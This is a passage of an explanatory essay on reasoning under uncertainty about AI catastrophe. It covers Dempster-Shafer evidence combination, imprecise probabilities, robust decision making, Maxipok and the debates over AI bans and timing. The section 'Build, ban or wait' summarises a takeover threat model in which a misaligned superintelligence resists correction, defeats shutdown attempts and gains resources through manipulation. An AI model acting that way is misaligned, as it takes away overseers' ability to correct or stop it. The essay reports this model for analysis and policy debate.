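| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| [0, 0, 1] | 0% | 100% | No answer | 50% |

The formula does worst in the third row, where weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it gives a probability of 100%. The same formula gives a 100% probability that Colonel Mustard is guilty, although Lohn says there is no basis for deciding how far above 80% the probability of guilt is. The triplets are more informative than the probabilities Lohn derives from them.

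They can also show where two groups disagree. Lohn points out that the sceptics' 0.1% could come from the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same tiny belief in a catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn does not claim that the groups actually think this. The concerned group argued that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the groups probably also differ on the evidence for a catastrophe.

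### Dempster's rule

The mathematics is much older than the debate about AI. In the 1960s the statistician Arthur Dempster generalised a method for deriving probabilities from observations. In a 1976 book, Shafer built a broader theory of evidence on Dempster's work and named its central rule after him.

Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. Suppose one expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant, [0.2, 0, 0.8], while another is 60% certain that there won't be one and otherwise ignorant, [0, 0.6, 0.4]. There are four possibilities to multiply out:

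- Only the first expert's evidence is good, which points to a catastrophe: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- Only the second expert's evidence is good, which points to no catastrophe: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Neither has good evidence, which leaves us ignorant: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- Both have good evidence, which is impossible because they contradict each other: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The rule discards the impossible 0.12 and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 0.88, so they add up to 1 again. The result is about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36]. Belief in a catastrophe is 9% and its plausibility is 45%.

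Lohn's appendix also uses two other methods. Yager's rule, named after the computer scientist Ronald Yager, counts the contradiction as extra ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. With equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of each pair of numbers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The three methods give very different answers for the same two experts:

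| Method | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.09, 0.55, 0.36] | 9% | 45% |
| Yager's rule | [0.08, 0.48, 0.44] | 8% | 52% |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0, 0, 1] | 0% | 100% |

Pooling eliminates all the evidence here because each expert has a zero where the other has a positive number, and multiplying by zero gives zero. The same weakness lets one extremely confident forecaster dominate a geometric mean of odds. Lohn's pooling example avoids this problem because neither expert has a zero. The experts' triplets of [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] combine into a sensible [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

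An analyst also has to interpret what the experts meant. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32%, because both experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 4%, because each expert supplies separate evidence of safety. An analyst given only "15%" and "20%" could not tell which answer was right.

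The 4% is also lower than either expert's own figure, which is reasonable if the two have separate evidence and would each have said 50% without it. AI experts mostly read the same papers and discuss the same incidents, so treating their opinions as independent would repeat the mistake of treating two pumps serviced by one mechanic as independent safeguards.

### Certainty about what nobody expected

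Lohn concedes that the rules can give paradoxical results, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh had devised the best-known example. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards every other combination as contradictory and divides 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The result is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

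The conclusion would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million. Now suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI will seize power, another is 99% sure that it will do no serious harm, and both assign the remaining 1% to AI causing an engineered pandemic. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule would give a belief of 100% that AI will cause the pandemic.

Shafer replied that the rule's result followed from what the experts had said. Each had ruled out the other's favourite, so if both were perfectly reliable, the third possibility had to be true. Real experts are fallible, so an analyst should first assign part of each opinion to ignorance. Cohen (2013) tests this remedy in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, using a similar example in which two analysts try to identify an object, one from photographs and the other from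 human intelligence reports. Discounting the first analyst's opinion by 1% and the second's by 2% cuts support for the unlikely answer from 100% to about 1%.

That gives a common-sense result, but Cohen finds it disturbing that such a small adjustment makes so much difference. The same discounts give the first analyst's favourite 66% support and the second's only 32%, although the analysts' reliability differs by just one percentage point. Discounts of 29% and 30% give a more sensible 42% and 40%, but nobody would choose such large discounts for analysts they trusted without first seeing them contradict each other. Anyone applying Shafer's theory must judge the analysts' reliability without considering what they said, whereas people ordinarily take a flat contradiction as a sign that at least one of them is unreliable.

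Other defenders change how they describe the problem. *Zadeh Example*, which accompanies a statistical software package, gets a realistic answer from Dempster's rule by representing the doctors' opinions as a small network. *DSmT* argues, against an earlier defence of this sort, that modifying the example leaves the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounts that an analyst introduces only after getting an absurd result.

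Yager's rule avoids the absurdity by giving the tumour 0.01% and assigning the remaining 99.99% to ignorance. This is a more faithful summary of two opinions that cannot both be right, though the patient learns almost nothing from it. The trouble also arises in less extreme cases. Brodzik and Enders, in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe two partly conflicting bodies of evidence for which Dempster's rule disagrees with ordinary probability theory. Anyone who uses Dempster's rule for AI should therefore report the experts' original triplets alongside the combined one.

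### Ellsberg's urns

Long before Lohn, economists and philosophers disputed whether a single probability can describe ignorance. Knight raised the question in 1921 by distinguishing risk from uncertainty, and Daniel Ellsberg gave it a precise form in 1961. He imagined two urns, each with 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls. The second has only red and black balls too, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour.

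Most people are indifferent between red and black within either urn, but they prefer to draw from the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. Let *p* be the probability they give to drawing red from the second urn. Preferring the first urn for red implies that *p* is below 50%. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is below 50%, which means *p* is above 50%, so no single value of *p* fits both preferences.

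Someone who applied the rational-choice approach with *p* at 50% would be indifferent between the urns. Ellsberg found that some people kept their preferences even after thinking about the contradiction, so those preferences are hard to dismiss as a mistake. These people seem to care about both what the odds are and how well they know them.

Someone who considers a range of probabilities can have these preferences without contradiction. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 0 to 100%, then so could the chance of black. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest average payoff values either bet on the second urn at $0 and either bet on the first at $50. But that person would also take a certain $1 over a bet on the second urn, even though the bet would pay $50 on average if every mixture of colours were equally likely.

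### Ranges of probability and foolish bets

An imprecise probability is a range instead of a single number, such as 2% to 20% for an AI catastrophe. Formally, it is a set of complete probability assignments, each consistent with the evidence. On one common rule, if an option has the highest expected utility under every assignment in the set, a rational person must choose it. If different options rank highest under different assignments, more than one is permissible.

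If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 1%, a range of 2% to 20% is enough to justify it, because every figure in the range is above the threshold. A range of 0.1% to 20% is compatible with either choice, since it includes figures on both sides of the threshold. This wider range is less decisive than a single estimate of, say, 5%, but it may describe the evidence more accurately.

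Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that ranges allow people to turn down free money. Suppose somebody offers a person two bets on the same event, one after the other, and tells them in advance that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. For anyone with a single probability, the average payoffs of the two bets add up to $5, so at least one must be worth taking. But if a person's range is 10% to 80%, bet A has an average payoff anywhere between +$12.50 and −$5, and bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. The common rule permits the person to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5.

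A government could make the same mistake. It might reject a safety programme because the danger from AI could be very small, then reject faster use of AI in medicine because the danger could be large, even if adopting both would certainly leave its citizens better off.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way is to plan ahead. This works for the two bets under the cautious rule, which maximises the minimum expected utility and which Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness*. A cautious person who has accepted A will also accept B, because B turns a possible average loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If they have refused A, they will refuse B too and gain nothing. Knowing this in advance, they accept A and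 then B.

Planning is harder to defend for people who follow the permissive rule. If they refused A, they must accept B to avoid the foolish sequence. Yet they have no money at stake and know no more about the event than before, so it is unclear why refusing A should oblige them to accept B.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, suggests treating imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness, like the boundary between bald and not bald. On this view, it could be definitely wrong to refuse both bets, because refusing both is wrong for every probability in the range, even though nothing settles which bet the person should have taken. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* adds that the single-number theory also has serious difficulty representing people who have no opinion. These replies weaken Elga's conclusion that rationality always demands a single number. They do not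 defend every rule for choosing with a range, and his bets remain a good test for such rules.

Using the midpoint of a range as a compromise also fails, because midpoints don't always add up as probabilities must. Suppose one forecaster gives an accident a 40% chance and an attack none, another gives an attack 40% and an accident none, and a third thinks neither will happen. The midpoint is 20% for an accident and 20% for an attack. All three forecasters rule out both happening together, so the chance of one or the other should be the sum, 40%. But the forecasts for one or the other also range from 0 to 40%, which gives a midpoint of 20%. In a published correction, Elga withdrew his claim that people who bet by midpoints must bet as if they had precise probabilities.

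A range can also be so wide that it gives no guidance. Some people argue that nobody can foresee the distant effects of any action, so no action is better than another from an impartial point of view. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, rejects this argument because it depends on imprecise probabilities. But disliking the argument's conclusion is a weak reason to think the evidence supports a precise number.

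### Choosing between policies

The same difficulty arises with belief and plausibility when someone has to act. With a threshold of 1%, combining the two experts' judgments by Dempster's rule justifies the measure, because belief (9%) and plausibility (45%) are both above the threshold. The judgment of the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] doesn't settle the matter, because belief (0.1%) is below the threshold and plausibility (99.7%) is above it.

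Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" plausibility figures may encourage more aggressive policies, but plausibility is highest where people know least. A disaster that nobody has studied has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and is 100% plausible. If nobody has studied whether banning AI would prevent the only cure for some future plague, a catastrophe caused by the ban is also 100% plausible. A policymaker who acted on plausibility alone would therefore bring back the strong precautionary principle, which can forbid both a technology and a ban on it.

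Lohn's practical recommendation is more modest and easier to accept. He wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. The answers could show whether an expert who says "5%" has studied good evidence of safety or has hardly any evidence at all. He admits that these answers may be no more accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had far less practice giving them. They might be more accurate if it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether a catastrophe will happen.

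### Testing policies across many futures

Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot list all the outcomes or justify a single probability for them. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, treats it as one of two basic obstacles to planning. The other is the number of combinations to consider. Ten uncertain factors with five possible values each produce almost ten million futures.

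Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such cases, called robust decision making, in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts first agree with the people concerned on the possible policies, the uncertain factors and what would count as failure. A computer then simulates each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. The analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails, then revise the policy and test it again. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best in the expected future but disastrous in others.

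An invented example with only four futures shows the idea. A score below zero is a failure.

| Future | Release AI quickly | Release it in stages | Halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 100 | 80 | −50 |
| AI is dangerous, with early warnings | −200 | 60 | 20 |
| AI is dangerous, without warnings | −1,000 | −900 | 20 |
| AI is easy to control, but rivals ignore any halt | 50 | 40 | −300 |

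Releasing AI in stages succeeds in three of the four futures, and each of the other policies succeeds in two. The important finding is that staged release fails when a dangerous system gives no warning, so analysts would next look for safeguards that work without warnings, such as limits on which computers a new system can reach. This step matters most for existential risks, because success in three futures is little reason to choose a policy if everyone dies in the fourth.

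Choosing a policy by counting the futures in which it succeeds would repeat the mistake of counting two outcomes and calling the odds even. If the analysts added three more versions of the future without warnings, staged release would succeed in only three of seven futures and a halt in five. The table is more useful for working out how likely danger without warning must be to change the choice. If the other three futures are equally likely, a halt has the higher average score only when the chance of danger without warning is above about 16%. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree on whether it is above 16%.

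Water planners have used the method on the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states and part of Mexico. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), by David Groves and other RAND analysts, describes their part in a study of the river's future that the US Bureau of Reclamation and the states published in 2012. There were no agreed probabilities for how climate change would affect the river, so the analysts simulated many combinations of supply and demand up to 2060. They found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was likely to fall too low if average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (18.5 cubic kilometres) and an eight-year drought brought less than 13 million a year.

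The analysts then tested packages of measures against these conditions. Saving water in cities and on farms was useful early in most futures, while some more expensive projects could wait until the river showed signs of drying. The states could therefore agree on what to do first without agreeing on a forecast. The method is harder to apply to AI. Engineers have measured the Colorado for a century and know how its reservoirs work, but nobody has a comparable model of how an advanced AI system and the governments around it would behave. A simulation would also miss any failure that its designers left out.

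### The odds behind a choice

Bayesian decision theorists, who represent every uncertainty by a probability, reply that people who refuse to give a number still act as though they had one. In the earlier example, the safety measure that cost 1 unit was worth adopting if the risk of an AI catastrophe was above 0.1%, so a government that understands the figures and rejects the measure is acting as though the risk were lower. Likewise, a government that chooses staged release over a halt is acting as though the chance of danger without warning were below about 16%.

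The reply shows that nobody can make such a decision without taking a position on the odds, but not that people have, or should have, one exact probability. Rejecting the safety measure is consistent with a risk of 0.09% or one in a billion, and it implies an upper limit on the risk only if the government compares expected costs and benefits. An observer would need many consistent choices to infer an exact probability. The people in Ellsberg's examples don't make such choices, and calling them irrational assumes that people should have exact probabilities, which is the point in dispute.

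Consistency is also a low standard. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, a p(doom) measures a person's confidence, and the theory requires only that one person's degrees of confidence be consistent with each other. One forecaster can consistently say 0.1% and another 90%, so consistency doesn't show that the evidence supports either number. Working out the odds behind a choice is still a useful check. A minister who puts the risk at no less than 1% but rejects the one-unit measure as poor value has made a mistake, whether using a single probability or a range.

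## Whether the future with AI has only two outcomes

A p(doom) divides possible futures into those in which AI causes an existential catastrophe and those in which it doesn't. This covers every case if the catastrophe is clearly defined. But a future without a catastrophe need not be splendid. "Catastrophe" and "splendid future" are contraries, so both can be false. For example, humanity might survive AI and then live for millions of years under mediocre governments.

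The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, leaves out this middle ground because it ignores how good the OK outcome is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that the rule makes sense only under an assumption it calls Dichotomy. The assumption is that almost all possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth close to nothing and the other worth a great deal, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside them.

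### A safer world that is worth less

To test the rule, the paper splits the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people do nothing special, and K₀ the average value of the future if they avoid it. The action changes these to P₁ and K₁. Its total effect on expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

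Suppose small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and fix in place more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the options compare as follows:

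- No world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- World government: 1 × 95 = 95

The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the world government does more harm than good. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it. In this example, the world government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

The example also shows how tight the clusters would have to be. If a policy can lower the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, any change of more than about 1% in the value of a surviving future matters more than that reduction in risk.

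One defence of Maxipok is that extinction is much easier to agree about than lesser losses. Nobody can measure a 5% loss in the value of all future civilisation, and some people would call a world government an improvement. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar point about the study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk*, but it also counts against Maxipok, because the rule covers more than extinction. If humanity lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress, many people would put that future in the good cluster, but Bostrom's original definition would count it as an existential catastrophe, according to Cremer and Kemp.

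### Three defences of Dichotomy

Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one, much as a planet captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation that had reached 1% of the possible value could expect to reach, say, 90% eventually. Forethought's paper gives a counterexample, an immortal dictator of the whole world, who might learn what is good and not care, or might choose never to find out.

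An economic version of Bostrom's argument is that people can satisfy their selfish wants as they grow rich, so even slightly moral people would eventually spend nearly everything on doing good. But some selfish wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, can never be fully satisfied. People may also be wrong about what is good, and spend their fortunes on, for example, building ever more temples to a favoured god.

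A ceiling on value, like the one that defeats Pascal's mugger, would also support Dichotomy. If a society of a hundred billion free and happy people already comes close to the ceiling, then so do most futures in which humanity survives and flourishes. The ceiling has to be low enough for this to be true, yet high enough that today's world hasn't already reached it. But it doesn't limit how bad a future can be. Ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad, however many there already are, so bad futures would be spread over a huge range instead of clustering near zero. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a minute chance of the worst future could make human survival bad on average, so that extinction would have the higher expected value.

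The remaining defence of the two-outcome view is that the best use of matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Futures devoted to it would then be splendid, and all others nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. On the other hand, a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life does not seem clearly worse than a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. The paper leaves the question open.

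Even if one use of resources is enormously better than the others, different groups may divide the resources. If people who pursue the best use control 30% of the stars and everyone else produces little of value, the future has about 30% of its possible value. The share could be anything from zero to 100%, and people today might be able to influence it. This is the most damaging objection in the paper because it also applies if most societies improve over time but a few never do.

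Doubt about Dichotomy also weakens it. Someone who thinks it may be true, but also takes seriously a theory on which futures vary smoothly, should give some probability to the futures in between, unless far more is at stake under Dichotomy than under the other theory. But this reasoning from stakes gives the most weight to whichever theory has the highest stakes, which leads back to fanaticism.

Maxipok could still be right if every change short of catastrophe faded away over millions of years, but the paper argues that AI could make some changes permanent. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals, so they could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Settlers around distant stars might also be able to hold off much stronger attackers, which would preserve the first division of space permanently. The paper considers a lasting change of this kind at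 least as likely this century as human extinction, though this is a guess about technologies nobody has built. If the guess is wrong and only extinction has lasting effects, Maxipok still has a problem, because its goal would then be the survival of any civilisation that humans started, including one run by machines that had killed all humans.

### One blow or many

People also use an either-or framing for how an AI catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at almost everything) causes a sudden disaster that kills everyone or ends civilisation's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh argues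 that people have wrongly treated the "social" risks of AI, such as disinformation and surveillance, as separate from the existential ones.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because they expect to be watched, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals have taken over household devices and can use them to attack power grids. None of this threatens humanity's survival on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, and because people no longer trust official information, governments cannot restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

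Some invented numbers show how such harms can compound. Suppose a healthy society has a one-in-1,000 chance of never recovering from a blackout on that scale. Loss of trust, mass unemployment and insecure communications each make recovery harder and multiply that chance by five. The chance of permanent collapse is then

0.1% × 5 × 5 × 5 = 12.5%

An analyst who studied only mass unemployment would find that it raises the chance only from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the weakened society, however, solving unemployment would lower the chance from 12.5% to 2.5%.

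An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), examined how existing AI systems might make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh adds an account of how the harms reinforce one another. A small failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it, feedback enlarges the failure, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes abruptly.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but little evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She considers this complexity realistic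 and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. Until researchers build and test these, the accumulative route is a plausible mechanism with no estimate of its probability.

The two routes can also overlap, since a society weakened by years of smaller disruptions would be less able to stop a system that tried to seize power. Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both. She recommends central control of the most advanced systems, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share warnings, as financial regulators do.

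Cremer and Kemp extend the criticism to the practice of studying one threat at a time. They think researchers should ask how much a process raises the chance of extinction in a particular state of the world, given how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond, rather than whether it is an existential risk. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet seems unlikely to kill everyone. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, the temperature would rise sharply while the survivors were trying to grow food. A list with separate entries for war and climate engineering would miss this danger.

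They also think that searching for a single threat that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers, because it is easier to tell a complete story about a machine that doesn't exist than about a climate scientists have measured. This warning about bias is fair, but missing evidence doesn't make a danger smaller. They do not want researchers to stop studying individual hazards.

### Extinction or present harms

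The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised makes a version of the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has made a similar one. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

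Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now.

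They find little evidence for the first premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply than warnings about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, though they accept some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not from a neutral party.

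Experiments provide more direct evidence about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions on one theme (AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits) or to a control group that saw no headlines. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

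Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

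One result was an exception, as people in the second study who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. With 69 registered hypotheses across the three studies, a few were likely to look significant by chance, and after correction for this the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger third study, where the rating was higher by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

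The survey experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a ministry has to divide a fixed budget, while a survey respondent can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

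Talking about present harms may even be the better way to interest people in governing AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Build, ban or wait

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an either-or choice outright. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review of such claims, El Louadi (2025) traces their case to an older three-step argument in which machines rapidly improve themselves, become superintelligent and have goals that are lethal to people.

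Swoboda and colleagues explain why people who accept this chain see only two possible outcomes. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so the system's goal will probably be slightly wrong. Since power helps with almost any goal, as Carlsmith argued, the system would resist correction. If it is also far better than people at planning and persuasion, it will defeat their attempts to shut it down. People would not get a second try, and safeguards that depend on correcting the system afterwards would be worthless.

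Critics reply that humanity would pass many checkpoints before such a disaster and could stop at any of them. People would have to build the system, automate the economy that supplies it and perhaps give it access to weapons. Swoboda and colleagues think these critics underestimate a superintelligence, which might obtain money and help through markets and manipulation, but find the checkpoints before it is built much more promising. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people should act before a superintelligence is built, but it doesn't show that it would be lethal.

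Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that a ban is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom doing nothing is also eventually fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive now, he assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

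(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% depends on using the average. Even with a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately, the average is 56 years, which is better than 40. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors, and that he had set aside the aim of minimising existential risk. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom nevertheless read the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

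Bostrom himself treats "now or never" as only a first step. His next model allows people to wait while research makes the launch safer, though some of them die in the meantime. The table shows the chance that someone alive today will live to see a successful launch, using a simplified version of this model in which 2.5% of people die each year and the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%.

| Launch | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk halves every year |
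|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 4 years | 47% | 61% | 88% |
| After 10 years | 43% | 64% | 78% |
| After 20 years | 36% | 57% | 60% |

When research makes little difference, waiting only means that more people die. When research works very quickly, a few years are enough. The longest delays are worthwhile when research falls between these extremes, and in most of Bostrom's cases they last less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before its full release, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

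His model also supports a ban if its inputs are pessimistic enough. With a 99% risk that never falls, launching leaves people an average of 14 more years of life instead of 40, so the best choice is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how large the risk is, how fast research can reduce it and whether to count future generations.

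Other proposals from 2026 also concern speed. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements or caps on computing power to delay human-level AI and give people more time to think before making irreversible decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to a slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whose forest is being cut down. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the danger comes from AI moving faster than governments, they can reduce it by slowing AI down or by learning to act faster.

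### When a sharp line is useful

Extinction is an either-or outcome, because even a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people who might rebuild. This is a reason to treat the deaths of the last 1% as a much greater loss than their number alone would justify, and, as in the ruin argument, to be wary of learning by trial and error. It doesn't make the choice of policy either-or, because a policy can reduce the chance of extinction by a little or a lot.

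Sharp lines are more useful in laws and treaties. A treaty could hardly prohibit "any system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe", since one group of experts might put the same system at 0.1% and another at 25%. But inspectors can check whether a data centre exceeds a fixed amount of computing power. The limit would be partly arbitrary, and a system just below it would be almost as dangerous as one just above, but everyone would know what the rule required.

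Cremer and Kemp think researchers have dismissed bans too readily. The usual alternative is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Officials would have to know years ahead which inventions will be dangerous and then adjust the pace of many connected fields worldwide, which isn't obviously easier than a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty that banned the hostile use of weather modification, after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. It is evidence that governments can give up a military technology, but weaker evidence that they would give up AI, which is much more profitable than weather weapons were.

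A limit based on computing power can also become outdated, because better algorithms may achieve the same results with less. Governments could revise it at fixed intervals, or let the treaty lapse unless they renew it, as Forethought's paper suggests for major international agreements. An expiry date makes a mistaken ban less likely to last forever, but a single failed negotiation could then remove a ban that was still needed. A treaty that stays in force until governments agree to change it would avoid that danger but make a bad limit harder to correct.
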